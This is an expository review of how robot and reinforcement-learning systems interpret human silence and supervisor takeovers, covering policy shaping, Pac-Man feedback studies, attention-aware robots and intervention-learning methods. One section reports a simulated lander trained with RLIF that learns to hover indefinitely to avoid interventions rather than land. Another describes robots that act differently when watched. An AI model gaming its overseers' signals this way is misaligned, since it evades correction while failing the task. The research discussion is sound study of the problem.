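In the reviews NeurIPS published with *Policy Shaping*, one reviewer asked how the method would handle a trainer who teaches a rat to pull a chain step by step and deliberately stops rewarding each earlier step. If the method ignores silence, Δ for merely approaching the chain stays positive forever. Griffith and colleagues replied that the trainer's judgements only guide exploration, and that what the learner has found out from the task's own rewards should guide it when the feedback fades. That answer is reasonable for a game with a score, but a learner that depends entirely on its trainer has no task rewards to learn from.

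### Counting silence as a key press

The simplest way to use silence in policy shaping is to count it as approval or disapproval. Cederborg and colleagues set C to 0.7, so if silence means approval, one silent step adds 1 to Δ and raises the probability that the action is good from 50% to 70%. A second silent step raises it to about 84% and a third to 93%. If silence means disapproval, the same three steps lower it to 30%, 16% and 7%.

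This rule gives silence the same weight as a key press, with a likelihood ratio of 7/3, or about 2.3. As the section on SABL showed, this is correct for a teacher who presses "bad" after every move she thinks is wrong, but few people do.

Cederborg and colleagues had good reason to care about silent steps, because their teachers gave a lot of feedback but were still silent 30% of the time on average.

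### The same games, mirrored

Cederborg and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of instructions from other differences between training sessions. If each person had trained a live learner, the learners would have made different moves, and some people would have had more useful moves to judge. So they filmed themselves playing *Pac-Man* and had everyone judge the same five-minute videos. Pac-Man paused after each move to give people time to respond.

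Each of the 26 volunteers first played the game for five minutes and judged a practice video. The researchers told them that one key meant "correct action" and another meant "bad action", but didn't mention silence. Everyone then followed these instructions to judge two more videos, one on each of two boards.

Next, the researchers explained that they were really studying what Pac-Man should do when it gets no feedback, and split the volunteers into two groups of 13. They had assigned people so as to keep the groups similar in playing skill, amount of feedback and share of positive feedback. The two groups got different instructions:

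| What the teacher does | Told that silence means no mistake | Told that silence means it could have done better |
|---|---|---|
| Presses "correct" | Only when sure that the move was the best one | When the move is reasonably good |
| Stays silent | When the move is reasonably good | When the move is not very good |
| Presses "bad" | Whenever Pac-Man could have done better | Only when sure that the move was a serious mistake |

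Both groups then judged the two videos again, with left and right reversed so that the games looked new. This let Cederborg and colleagues compare each person's judgements of the same moves before and after the instructions.

To measure how useful each person's judgements were, the researchers gave them to a fresh learner, let it play 1,000 games and averaged its scores. The learner always mastered these boards eventually, with or without help, so a higher average means that it mastered them sooner.

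| Source of the judgements | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher | 444 | 372 |
| People with open instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means good | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means bad | 459 | 410 |

The researchers had expected the simulated teacher to do best, but people with open instructions beat it on both boards. The simulated teacher marked any departure from a single winning strategy as bad, even when the move would also have won, whereas people accepted more than one good strategy.

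### Why one instruction did harm

Compared with open instructions, the group told that silence means good lost 15 points on the first board and 42 on the second, where the loss removed most of the benefit of having a teacher. The other group lost only 3 points on each board.

Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may already tend to use silence as approval, and that trying to impose any particular meaning makes the results worse. A simpler explanation is that the instructions changed the meaning of both keys as well as silence. People in the first group were supposed to press "bad" whenever a better move existed, and "correct" only for the best one. The scores in the table presumably come from learners that ignored silence, as in the original method. Such a learner would have discarded this group's approval of reasonably good moves and kept its criticism of them. The remaining feedback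 would have been much like that of the simulated teacher, which also criticised good moves that differed from its own choice, and the scores are almost identical (447 and 371 against 444 and 372).

Teachers who were told that silence means "bad" pressed "correct" for any decent move and "bad" only for serious mistakes. Because they approved moves by pressing a key, a learner that ignores silence loses little of their feedback. This would explain why these teachers did about as well as those given open instructions.

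Spence improved children's interpretation of an experimenter's silence by telling them what it meant, without changing the experimenter's habits. The Pac-Man instructions changed the teachers' habits, but the learner's interpretation of silence didn't change to match. Such instructions are useful only if the learner interprets silence the way the teachers were told it would.

The silence-good instruction was also hard to follow. A move can be reasonably good without being the best, so a careful teacher had reason both to stay silent and to press "bad". In both groups, silence ranked between the two keys. A learner that treats silence as a full "correct" or a full "bad" therefore exaggerates what these teachers meant.

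#### How firm the scores are

The published margins of error for the human teachers are small, about 1 to 2 points on board 2 and 4 to 6 on board 3. But they treat every learning run as a separate observation, even though the researchers ran 30 learners on each person's judgements. Treating each teacher as one observation would, at worst, widen the margin on the difference from open instructions to about 11 points on board 2 and 36 on board 3. The silence-good group's losses of 15 and 42 points are larger than even these margins. The other group's losses of 3 points could easily be chance.

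Scores on board 3 also varied for a reason unrelated to the teachers. Some learners discovered they could eat the centre pellet first, which brought quick points but sometimes let the ghost trap them. They occasionally learned this late, and some didn't settle on good play until around game 750.

Another weakness is that the special instructions always came second, after people had judged the same games once and had learned what the study was about. Their later judgements could have improved with practice or worsened with tiredness. If some people recognised the games despite the mirroring, they may also have repeated their earlier answers. None of this can easily explain the gap between the two instructed groups, because both went through the videos in the same order. But it makes the comparison with open instructions less certain, and half of the volunteers should have received the special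 instructions first.

### When silence was counted as good

Cederborg and colleagues then reused the judgements made under open instructions and changed only how the learner interpreted the silent steps. The learner did better on both boards when it took silence to mean good. The same was true with the judgements of the two instructed groups, even though one group believed that silence would mean bad. The researchers show these results as learning curves without average scores, so it's hard to say how large the benefit was.

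Cederborg and colleagues ran a check that undermines this result's apparent support for the blank trials law as a design rule. They dropped the human judgements and labelled every filmed move good, then every filmed move bad. The learner did significantly better when all the moves were labelled good. No teacher was involved in either case, so the advantage must have come from the filmed moves themselves.

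The filmed players were trying to win and sometimes did, while a player who moves at random almost always dies. Nearly any filmed move is therefore more likely to be good than a random one. Labelling the filmed moves good pushes the learner towards copying the players, which is a form of learning from demonstration.

A made-up example shows how this can produce the result for the silent steps. Suppose 80% of the filmed moves are good and the teachers' silences are uninformative, with a likelihood ratio of 1. A move that met with silence still has an 80% chance of being good. But policy shaping starts every move at 50%, with no adjustment for the skill of the players who made these ones. Counting silence as approval raises the figure to 70%, and counting it as disapproval lowers it to 30%. Approval therefore gives an estimate closer to the correct 80%, even though the silence carries no information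 about the move.

Reading silence as good can work better than reading it as bad, even if these teachers were using silence to express mild disapproval, as the second group's instructions asked. If they were twice as likely to be silent after a bad move as after a good one, the ratio would be 0.5 and the chance that a move met with silence was good would fall from 80% to 67%, which is still much closer to 70% than to 30%.

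If the moves came from a beginner, reading the same uninformative silence as bad would be more accurate than reading it as good. If only 20% of the moves were good, reading silence as bad would put the share of good moves at 30%, and reading it as good would put it at 70%. A newly started virtual dog, which runs the right way about a quarter of the time, is much closer to this beginner than to the filmed players.

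Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that the experiment needs repeating in tasks where positive and negative labels are useful to different degrees. They could also check it with the existing videos. For each teacher, they could pick moves at random, as many as that teacher had left without comment, and label them good. If the real silences helped the learner more than these random labels did, the teachers' choice of when to stay silent must have carried information.

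They also suggest fitting the interpretation to each teacher. One person's silence might mean that a move was acceptable but not the best, another's that it was bad but not disastrous, and a third's nothing at all. I-SABL already estimates how a trainer uses silence, but its model only has right and wrong actions, so it couldn't distinguish an acceptable move from the best one.

### A teacher who may have looked away

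The *Pac-Man* teachers watched a video that paused for them, so most of their silences were probably deliberate. At home, a person might leave a robot to practise while she cooks. If the robot can't tell when she is watching, it has to consider that she may be silent because she didn't see the action.

Let q be the probability that the teacher isn't watching, in which case she is always silent. Let s⁺ and s⁻ be how often she is silent after correct and incorrect actions when she is watching. The likelihood ratio of her silence is then

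[q + (1 − q)s⁺] ÷ [q + (1 − q)s⁻]

As q rises towards 1, the top and bottom both approach 1 and so does the ratio. Take a teacher who, while watching, is silent after 60% of correct actions and 10% of incorrect ones:

| Chance that she isn't watching | Silent after a correct action | Silent after an incorrect action | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the action was correct, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
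| 0% | 60% | 10% | 6.0 | 86% |
| 10% | 64% | 19% | 3.4 | 77% |
| 30% | 72% | 37% | 1.9 | 66% |
| 50% | 80% | 55% | 1.5 | 59% |
| 90% | 96% | 91% | 1.05 | 51% |

Even if she looks away only 10% of the time, the ratio falls by almost half, because she was rarely silent after incorrect actions and inattention nearly doubles those silences. For a teacher with the opposite habits, the ratio starts at one-sixth and rises towards 1 in the same way.

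The last column also gives the value of C that policy shaping should use for each of this teacher's silences. Cederborg and colleagues' value of 0.7 would suit her if she missed about 22% of the moves. Her key presses need a separate C, because a press shows that she was there.

### Robots that behave differently when watched

Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz (2018), in *Policy Shaping with Supervisory Attention Driven Exploration*, accounted for attention differently, by changing what the robot tries. In their example, a robot putting away dishes should experiment while someone is there to stop it and stick to what it knows when alone, because an unsupervised mistake could leave broken glass all over the kitchen.

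The algorithm AMPS (attention-modified policy shaping) keeps two lists for each situation, one of actions a teacher has seen and one of actions that have received more positive than negative feedback. While someone is watching, the robot is equally likely to try an action that isn't on the first list or repeat one from the second. When nobody is watching, it chooses from the second list. If the list it needs is empty, it uses ordinary policy shaping.

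AMPS doesn't count silence as a judgement, but silence still affects what the robot does. Once the teacher has watched an action without comment, that action is neither new nor approved, so the robot will tend to avoid it as long as it has new or approved actions to choose from, much as if the teacher had mildly disapproved. This suits a reward-focused teacher, but with a punishment-focused one, the robot would neglect actions she was satisfied with.

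In a simulation, the robot had to push a cup across a table to a spot at the edge without knocking it off. The simulated teacher responded to 90% of the actions it watched. When the teacher watched 20 of the 100 attempts, AMPS collected 44% more reward than ordinary policy shaping. The advantage fell to 26% when the teacher watched half the time and to 6% when it watched throughout, as one would expect if AMPS helps by making good use of limited attention.

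Kessler Faulkner and colleagues repeated the task with a real robot and 14 people, four of whom they excluded because of robot or human error. The participants watched some of the attempts and sat behind a curtain during the rest. The two algorithms' rewards did not differ significantly, either in the laboratory (p = 0.79) or when training continued in simulation (p = 0.085), though with ten people the study could have detected only a large difference. The researchers fixed the periods of attention in advance, so the robot did not have to detect whether anyone was watching.

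#### A red jacket and an overhead camera

A year later, the robot could ask for its teacher's attention and check whether the teacher was paying attention. Kessler Faulkner, Gutierrez and colleagues (2019), in *Active Attention-Modified Policy Shaping*, point out that earlier methods treated a lack of feedback the same way whether the teacher was absent or was watching and chose not to respond. Their robot asks for feedback only if no action in the current situation has received more positive than negative judgements, and only after leaving the teacher alone for a set number of actions.

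The robot in their experiment sorted coloured cups into two groups while 12 participants divided their time between teaching it and copying out words by hand at another table. The participants wore red jackets. Before each action, a camera above the robot's table scanned the area in front of it for red, and if it detected any, the robot announced that it had seen the person.

Participants copied an average of 136 words when the robot chose when to ask for feedback, compared with 77 when they decided for themselves when to check on it. They also gave feedback on fewer actions (3.0 instead of 5.8 out of 12). The robot's learning afterwards did not differ significantly between the two conditions, but 12 actions is very little training. In a longer simulation, the robot that asked for feedback collected 11% more reward than one that got attention at regular intervals, with feedback on about 19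 actions instead of 185.

Detecting a jacket is a crude way to measure attention. Participants at the other table could glance at the robot, but the camera would have counted them as absent. Someone standing in front of the robot could have been thinking about the word list. The system also missed anyone who walked up in the middle of an action.

Even so, an imperfect detector can recover much of the information in silence. Suppose the teacher in the last table watches half the time, and a detector reports that she is watching for 95% of the actions she watches and 20% of those she doesn't. When it reports that she is watching, there is a 17% chance that she isn't. The likelihood ratio of her silence at those steps is 2.6, compared with 1.5 with no detector and 6 with a perfect one.

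Asking for feedback should help in a similar way. If the robot says "Please give me feedback", sees the teacher arrive and still gets no response after its action, the silence is less likely to be due to inattention. But a teacher the robot has just called over will probably say something, so such silences should be rare.

In 2018, Kessler Faulkner and colleagues planned to replace preset attention with noisy sensing, following earlier systems that estimated people's engagement from their posture, movements and social signals. Later work developed other parts of the method. *Information Transfer of Actions in Unexplored States using Policy Shaping* (Sarraf and Short, 2024) describes a robot that, when alone in a situation where it has no approved actions, looks for actions similar to ones a person approved elsewhere. *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces* (Wei, Kessler Faulkner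 and Thomaz) uses a neural network to learn which actions are good from noisy feedback, so the robot doesn't need a separate entry for every situation. Even with better sensing of attention, both methods would still need a way to interpret an attentive teacher's silence.

### Checking feedback against results

An attentive teacher can also give wrong feedback. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (2021) treats inattention and inaccuracy as separate problems and uses a different algorithm for each. For inaccurate teachers, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) introduced REPaIR, a filter that checks feedback against the task's own reward.

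For each combination of situation, action and feedback, REPaIR records the highest total reward of any attempt that included it. It rescales this number so that the worst result so far is 0 and the best is 1. The trust in the teacher's feedback is this rescaled number if she praised the action, and 1 minus it if she criticised the action. The filter keeps feedback with high trust, reverses feedback with very low trust and discards the rest. The idea is that an action can't be disastrous if the robot has done very well in an attempt that included it.

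The researchers tested this in a simulation where the teacher was right in anywhere from none to all of the situations. When she was right in 40% of them, policy shaping did better with the filter than without it at all ten values of C they tried. When she was always right, it did better with the filter at six of the ten values and worse at three. A designer who doesn't know how reliable a teacher will be would therefore usually do better with the filter. The filter was less suitable for two methods based on TAMER. When feedback was perfect, it made one of them worse at five of the ten settings and the other at six.

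In the robot version, the "teacher" was a camera system that gave positive feedback whenever the gripper moved closer to a cup. In a quarter of the positions, the gripper hid the cup completely, so the system couldn't detect progress and tended to give negative feedback. The learner then received a missing observation as disapproval, which is the same error as reading an absent trainer's silence as "wrong". The robot collected slightly more reward with REPaIR than with policy shaping at C = 0.8 (1,788 against 1,680) and much more than at C = 0.2 (1,027), but with five runs of each, the differences weren't statistically significant.

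Other researchers have worked on the accuracy of feedback. Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a learner's trust in advice should depend on the situation, because a person can be right in some situations and wrong in others. *Using Learning Curve Predictions to Learn from Incorrect Feedback* presents another reward-based filter, and *CANDERE-COACH* (2024) reports learning from feedback that was up to 40% wrong.

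A filter like REPaIR could help with the problem in the *Pac-Man* study. The learner could provisionally count each silence as approval, then use the game's score to decide whether to keep, reverse or discard that interpretation. It wouldn't need to instruct the teacher or follow a fixed rule about what silence means, and it could interpret the same person's silence differently in different situations. But a good result might only show that the move was good, as with the filmed players, so the learner would still have to compare silent steps with others before concluding anything about the teacher. The filter also needs a task with a reliable score, and trainers often give feedback because the task doesn't have one.

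## Supervisors who take over a robot only when it goes wrong

Someone supervising a self-driving car usually leaves the wheel alone while the car drives well and takes over when it starts to skid. She is in effect a punishment-focused trainer who gives no explicit feedback on most steps.

Taking over also does something that pressing a "bad" key can't, because the supervisor shows the robot what to do instead. The robot's records then contain three kinds of step:

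- *Before a takeover:* the robot's last few actions were not good enough.
- *During a takeover:* the supervisor demonstrates how to recover.
- *Undisturbed:* the robot's actions were good enough, although she might have chosen better ones.

The simplest way for a robot to learn from an expert is behavioural cloning, in which it copies recorded demonstrations. Its small errors soon take it into situations the expert never got into, where it has nothing to copy. In DAgger, a standard remedy, the robot acts and the expert says what she would have done in every situation it reached, which is a lot of work for her. In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), she takes over whenever she likes and the robot copies only what she does while in control, so the steps where she leaves it alone have no effect on its training.

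### Keeping the cost below a threshold

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, presented an algorithm that also uses the undisturbed steps, called EIL (expert intervention learning). It rests on three assumptions about the expert:

1. She considers certain actions in certain situations good enough.
2. While the robot keeps to these, she doesn't intervene, even if she would have acted differently.
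3. As soon as it departs from them, she takes over and brings it back.

If these assumptions hold, the expert is always silent after a good enough action and never after a worse one. The likelihood ratio of her silence is then infinite, so a single silent step shows that the action was good enough, but not whether it was the best. Spencer and colleagues accept this limit, arguing that a robot could learn the best action in every state only by asking the expert in every state.

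EIL gives each action a in each situation s a cost, Q(s, a), and the robot takes the action with the lowest cost. Unlike the Q of Q-learning, this isn't an estimate of long-term reward. It is just a score that should satisfy one condition for each kind of step, where B is a fixed threshold:

| Kind of step | Condition | Penalty for breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
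| Shortly before a takeover | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| During a takeover | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

After each round of driving, EIL adjusts the costs to minimize the total penalty over all the data so far. A constant, λ, sets how much the demonstrations count relative to the other two kinds of step. Spencer and colleagues used λ = 1 and B = 0.

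With B = 0, an action that has a cost of 0.4 and draws no intervention incurs a penalty of 0.4, so training lowers its cost. Once the cost is at or below 0, further silence has no effect. But an action that the expert demonstrates must have a lower cost than every alternative. In EIL, silence therefore means that the robot's action is acceptable, not that it is better than other acceptable actions.

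As published, all three penalties are 0 if every action has a cost of exactly 0, even though the robot has then learned nothing. A working version presumably needs a margin or some other way to rule this out.

The designer must also decide how many steps before a takeover to mark as bad. Spencer and colleagues marked the last 15, or about 3 metres of driving, because their robot planned 15 steps ahead. They suggest that a Bayesian method like the one Loftin and colleagues used could infer the right number for a particular expert.

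The journal version, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), gives an example of what a robot misses if it learns only from corrections. Turning left at a fork leads to a place where the expert always takes over and demonstrates the way out, while turning right causes no trouble. HG-DAgger can copy the expert's recovery perfectly and still turn left every time, because its data contain nothing about the fork, whereas EIL marks the left turn as bad.

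### A model car in a corridor

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car that chose among 64 short manoeuvres. In simulation, the expert was a program with a hand-tuned cost function. On a straight corridor and a right turn, EIL learned from fewer expert actions and fewer total steps than HG-DAgger, DAgger and behavioural cloning.

HG-DAgger is EIL without the first two penalties, so this comparison serves as an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a method to see what that part contributes. But it removes the undisturbed steps and the steps before a takeover together, so the benefit could come from either.

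The researchers also varied how readily the simulated expert intervened. The robot learned best from a moderately tolerant expert. An expert who took over at the slightest fault prevented instructive mistakes, and one who hardly ever took over gave the robot too little to learn from.

They then had a person supervise the real car on the right turn, in up to 24 rounds of 70 steps:

| Driver | Expert's steps needed | Total steps needed | Jerkiness of steering | Mean distance from obstacles |
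|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | Over 1,680 | Over 1,680 | 0.0090 | 0.34 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.44 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.40 m |
| The person | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.68 m |

"Steps needed" means the number of steps before the car consistently avoided collisions, which it never did with behavioural cloning. HG-DAgger needed half as many steps as EIL, and fewer steps from the expert, the opposite of the simulation result. But HG-DAgger steered much more jerkily. Spencer and colleagues explain that its data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries, while EIL also learned from the smooth stretches when nobody intervened.

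On the real car, the extra data seem to have made the driving smoother without speeding up learning. The 2020 paper concluded from these numbers that learning only from recoveries can harm performance. The journal version repeats the numbers and calls them a "clear performance boost" from implicit feedback, but that claim is harder to defend. The person had also practised intervening consistently, and the table doesn't show how much results varied between runs.

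The journal version adds a test with an inconsistent expert. A neural network supervised a simulated racing car and often gave very different scores to similar-looking situations, so it treated some bad steps as good and some good ones as bad. EIL and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then stopped improving. Since HG-DAgger ignores steps where the expert doesn't intervene, mistaking bad steps for good ones can't be the only reason both methods stopped improving.

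### A takeover as a reward of −1

EIL and HG-DAgger both copy the expert's recoveries, so they perform worse if she is a poor driver. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) relies mainly on when she takes over, because people can often spot a mistake more easily than they can correct it. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a robot that copies her learns to brake hard at the last moment, when it would do better to avoid getting so close.

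RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step. A standard algorithm then looks for the policy with the most long-term reward.

An undisturbed step therefore counts as zero in the update, as silence presumably did for Cobot. The zero does less harm here because it is the highest reward the robot can get, so it can't lower the value of an approved action. The algorithm also passes later penalties back to earlier steps, so the designer doesn't have to decide how many steps before a takeover to mark as bad. With γ = 0.99, an action that always leads to a takeover 30 steps later has a value of −0.74, even though the supervisor was silent when the robot took it.

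Luo and colleagues tested how much the timing of takeovers matters. One kind of simulated expert usually took over (95% of the time, for example) when her own action was better than the robot's by a set margin, and seldom otherwise (5%). Silence from such an expert has a likelihood ratio of 19. Another kind took over at random, so her silence had a ratio of 1. These are the results with the least skilled experts, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100:

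| Task | Expert's own score | RLIF, informed takeovers | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking | About 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping | About 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

Informed takeovers let the robot far outperform its supervisor. With a highly skilled expert at walking, the timing made little difference (109 against 107), perhaps because the robot could learn from the expert's actions during takeovers. A version of HG-DAgger with random takeovers scored 113 with the same expert, so RLIF was not the best method at every level of expertise, contrary to the paper's claim.

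These simulated experts could judge a task very well even if they performed it badly. That is plausible for some people and tasks, but the robot did worse when Luo and colleagues made the experts' judgement less accurate. The comparisons also change when the experts take over but keep the undisturbed steps, so they don't show what the zeros contribute.

RLIF also worked when a person supervised a real robot arm. The arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with 1.5 mm to spare, and succeeded every time after six rounds of training, which took about 20 minutes. It unfolded a cloth 95% of the time after seven rounds.

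#### The lander that stays in the air

A robot can avoid takeovers without doing its job. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated spacecraft whose supervisor stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. A program trained with RLIF learned to stay away from the ground altogether.

Under RLIF's rewards, a perfect landing and endless hovering both earn 0. The supervisor was prompt and attentive, and her silence correctly indicated that nothing dangerous was happening, but it didn't show whether the craft was making progress. If she intervened whenever the craft departed from the best action, only the best policy would avoid intervention. Many policies avoid it when she objects only to a single dangerous move, and most of them are useless.

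Pronovost and colleagues propose RIFT (residual intervention fine-tuning), which starts from a policy π₀ that already has some idea of the task, for instance from copying demonstrations. At each step the robot receives

−φ(s, a) − ω × (difference between its policy and π₀)

where φ(s, a) is the probability of a takeover and ω sets how strongly the robot should stick to its old habits. An undisturbed step still earns 0 for the silence. But among policies that avoid takeovers, RIFT prefers the one closest to π₀.

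In the experiments, RIFT landed the craft. It also improved on the starting policy, π₀, for a wide range of supervisors, while RLIF did well only when takeovers were very informative. However, π₀ has to supply the information that is missing when the supervisor doesn't take over, so if π₀ only hovered, nothing would lead RIFT to land the craft.

### Estimating the chance of a takeover

A supervisor may also leave a mediocre action alone because taking over is too much trouble. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) allows for this by modelling how she decides whether to intervene. If a robot arm moves quickly towards a glass jar, she will probably grab the controls, but she may not bother if the jar is plastic. She also has to decide before she sees the robot's next action, so her decision depends on what she expects the robot to do.

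In simplified form, the model is

probability of a takeover = Φ(advantage − c)

Here the advantage is how much better she thinks her own action would be than what she expects from the robot, and c is the effort of taking over. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 (Φ(0) is 50%). Two invented values of c show how much effort matters:

| Effort, c | Silent when her advantage is 0 | Silent when her advantage is 2 | Likelihood ratio of silence |
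|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 5.3 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 84% | 1.2 |

If taking over is easy, a supervisor's silence is good evidence that she expected the robot to do about as well as she would, but it is almost no evidence of this if taking over is hard.

MILE trains two neural networks together, one for the robot's policy and one for the supervisor's expectations of the robot. If the model predicts a takeover with probability p, a step without a takeover adds −ln(1 − p) to the loss, and a takeover adds −ln p. During a takeover, the policy also learns to copy the supervisor's actions. The model calculates p using the robot's policy in place of the supervisor's, so each step without a takeover makes the policy favour the actions she seems to have expected, since she let them happen.

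This differs from copying everything the robot did while nobody intervened. According to Korkmaz and Bıyık, two earlier methods, IWR and Sirius, do copy those actions, but weight them differently from the person's. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020), which introduced IWR, notes that people tend to take over at bottlenecks, where the robot has to get a difficult movement right. IWR gives takeovers extra weight so that the long, easy stretches don't outweigh them.

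In four simulated tasks, MILE matched or beat HG-DAgger, RLIF, IWR and Sirius. The simulated supervisors followed MILE's own model of intervention, which gave it an advantage. In another test, a person supervised a real robot arm that had to put an octagonal block through a matching hole. MILE reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts, while HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius barely improved.

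The closest thing to an ablation is the comparison with HG-DAgger, which imitates the supervisor's corrections and has no term for the steps where the supervisor doesn't intervene. The comparison suggests that the intervention model helps, but it again removes both those steps and the timing of takeovers at once, so it can't separate their effects.

Korkmaz and Bıyık also checked the model on ten people, who took over between 30% and 40% of the time. It predicted their takeovers better than an ordinary neural network, and better than always predicting no takeover. This is useful evidence because the method depends on people deciding roughly as the model assumes. But the model uses only the current situation, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover. It also assumes the supervisor knows what the robot is likely to do.

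### Mistakes that pass as approved

Supervisors often wait before taking over. In *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) found that delays occurred naturally while they collected data. Their expert sometimes didn't react in time, sometimes held back to give the robot a chance, and sometimes took over too late to prevent a crash. The researchers also expect people to tolerate more small errors as the robot improves and earns their trust.

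Correcting a robot can create misplaced trust. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) points out that people may assume a robot won't make the same mistake twice. A supervisor who has corrected a bad turn might then watch that turn less closely. If the robot got it wrong again and she didn't step in, it would treat the lack of correction as approval.

Real takeovers seem to follow a run of poor steps more than a single wrong action. *Q-OIL* (2026) studied eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks and found that they tended to step in when progress had stalled. It also reports that the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, so a takeover isn't proof that the robot's latest action was wrong.

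#### Ten drives down a corridor

Suppose a robot car makes ten decisions, or steps, a second. In each of ten drives, it goes straight for 60 steps and then drifts towards the wall for up to 40 more. As in EIL, the designer marks the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad and all other steps without intervention as good enough.

| Supervisor | Drifting steps | Drifting steps counted as approved | Likelihood ratio of "approval" |
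|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over after 15 drifting steps | 150 | 0 | Infinite |
| Takes over after 40 drifting steps | 400 | 250 (63%) | 1.6 |
| Takes over after 40 in four drives, never in the other six | 400 | 340 (85%) | 1.2 |

The supervisor in the last row trusts the car to straighten out, and in six drives it does so just in time. All 600 good steps count as approved, but so do most of the drifting ones. The labelling rule still treats her silence as conclusive, even though it is now almost no evidence that a step was good.

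RLIF works better with a supervisor who takes over late than with one who trusts the robot and lets its drifts pass. If every drift ends in a takeover 40 steps after it begins, the first drifting step has a value of about −0.68, so the robot learns to avoid it. If only four in ten drifts end in a takeover, the value is about −0.27, which is still worse than going straight. But if the supervisor never takes over during a drift, the value of that step is 0, the same as for perfect driving.

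#### Widening the window

Marking more steps as bad to allow for late reactions mislabels good steps whenever the supervisor was prompt. *ValueFormer* (2026), which trains a program to detect robot failures, uses a more careful method. It starts the "bad" label 1.5 seconds before the takeover and leaves the period from 5 to 1.5 seconds before it out of that part of the training, in effect treating silence during that period as a missing observation.

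At ten steps a second, these times correspond to 15 and 50 steps. Applied to the ten drives, the rules compare as follows:

| Labels before a takeover | Drifting steps approved, late supervisor | Drifting steps approved, trusting supervisor | Good steps condemned, prompt supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 15 steps bad | 250 | 340 | 0 |
| Last 40 steps bad | 0 | 240 | 250 |
| Last 15 bad, the 35 before them left out | 0 | 240 | 0 |

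In this example, leaving out the doubtful steps works best, although it also discards 350 good steps from the prompt supervisor's drives. None of the rules helps with the six drives in which the trusting supervisor never took over, because there is no takeover to count back from.

*Learning from Mistakes* (2026), which trains a driving model on takeovers, instead labels the second before each takeover with a written description of the danger, so that the model learns to recognise trouble sooner. The takeover data excludes the undisturbed driving before that second, so training on this data can't treat the lack of a takeover as approval.

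#### Asking how tolerant the supervisor was

Zhu and colleagues' own remedy, LfDI (learning from delayed intervention), uses information about the supervisor's tolerance. They assume that she takes over once the robot's recent errors add up to more than a threshold, α, which is low for a focused supervisor and high for a distracted one.

Suppose a focused supervisor tolerates up to 2 points of error before taking over (α = 2), and a distracted one tolerates up to 10 (α = 10). A stretch that made the distracted supervisor take over is worse than one the focused supervisor left alone, because the first must contain more than 10 points of error and the second at most 2. But a stretch the distracted supervisor left alone could contain 8 points, and one that made the focused supervisor take over might contain only 3. LfDI therefore compares a takeover with a stretch without one only if the supervisor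 was at least as tolerant during the takeover as during the other stretch.

LfDI uses these comparisons to learn a cost for each action. It then trains the robot to copy the expert on the steps she controlled and to keep the cost low on all steps, including those where she did not take over. A step without a takeover can therefore have a high cost if it resembles steps that led to one.

Zhu and colleagues report fewer crashes, with no loss of performance, in simulated driving and with a simulated humanoid robot. The cost function could become unrealistic when trained only on the comparisons, so they also trained it on the expert's actions with random errors of known size added.

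The method requires a value for α. Zhu and colleagues asked their human experts about it after each takeover, on the grounds that people usually know in hindsight how late they were. That is reasonable for a late takeover, but an expert who never noticed a drift can't report having tolerated it.

### Judging undisturbed steps by their results

Some recent systems learn from steps where the supervisor does not intervene, without assuming that she approves of them. *ALOE* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A human supervisor takes over when damage is imminent, such as when the robot is about to drop a phone. If the robot fails in some other way or runs out of time, she demonstrates the correction afterwards.

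When this supervisor doesn't take over, we can infer little more than that the phone is safe. The supervisor may let both a clumsy grasp and a good one pass, so the likelihood ratio for a good grasp could be close to 1. ALOE stores the steps without takeovers from both successful and failed attempts, and uses them with the corrections to estimate how good each action is.

*RL Token* (2026) likewise includes both the robot's own steps and the person's corrections in its training data. The supervisor also separately labels each attempt a success or a failure. If an unnoticed drift ends in a crash, the failure label lets the robot learn that something went wrong even though the supervisor didn't intervene. In the six drives where the car straightened out just in time, the supervisor would probably have recorded a success, and the robot would still have received no negative feedback about the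 drift.

Watching for every mistake also takes a lot of the supervisor's attention. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes ThriftyDAgger, a method in which the robot asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, with a limit on how often it can ask. If the supervisor looks only when the robot asks, her silence at other times has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the robot can't use it to check whether it was right not to ask.

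## Users of chat assistants who give no rating

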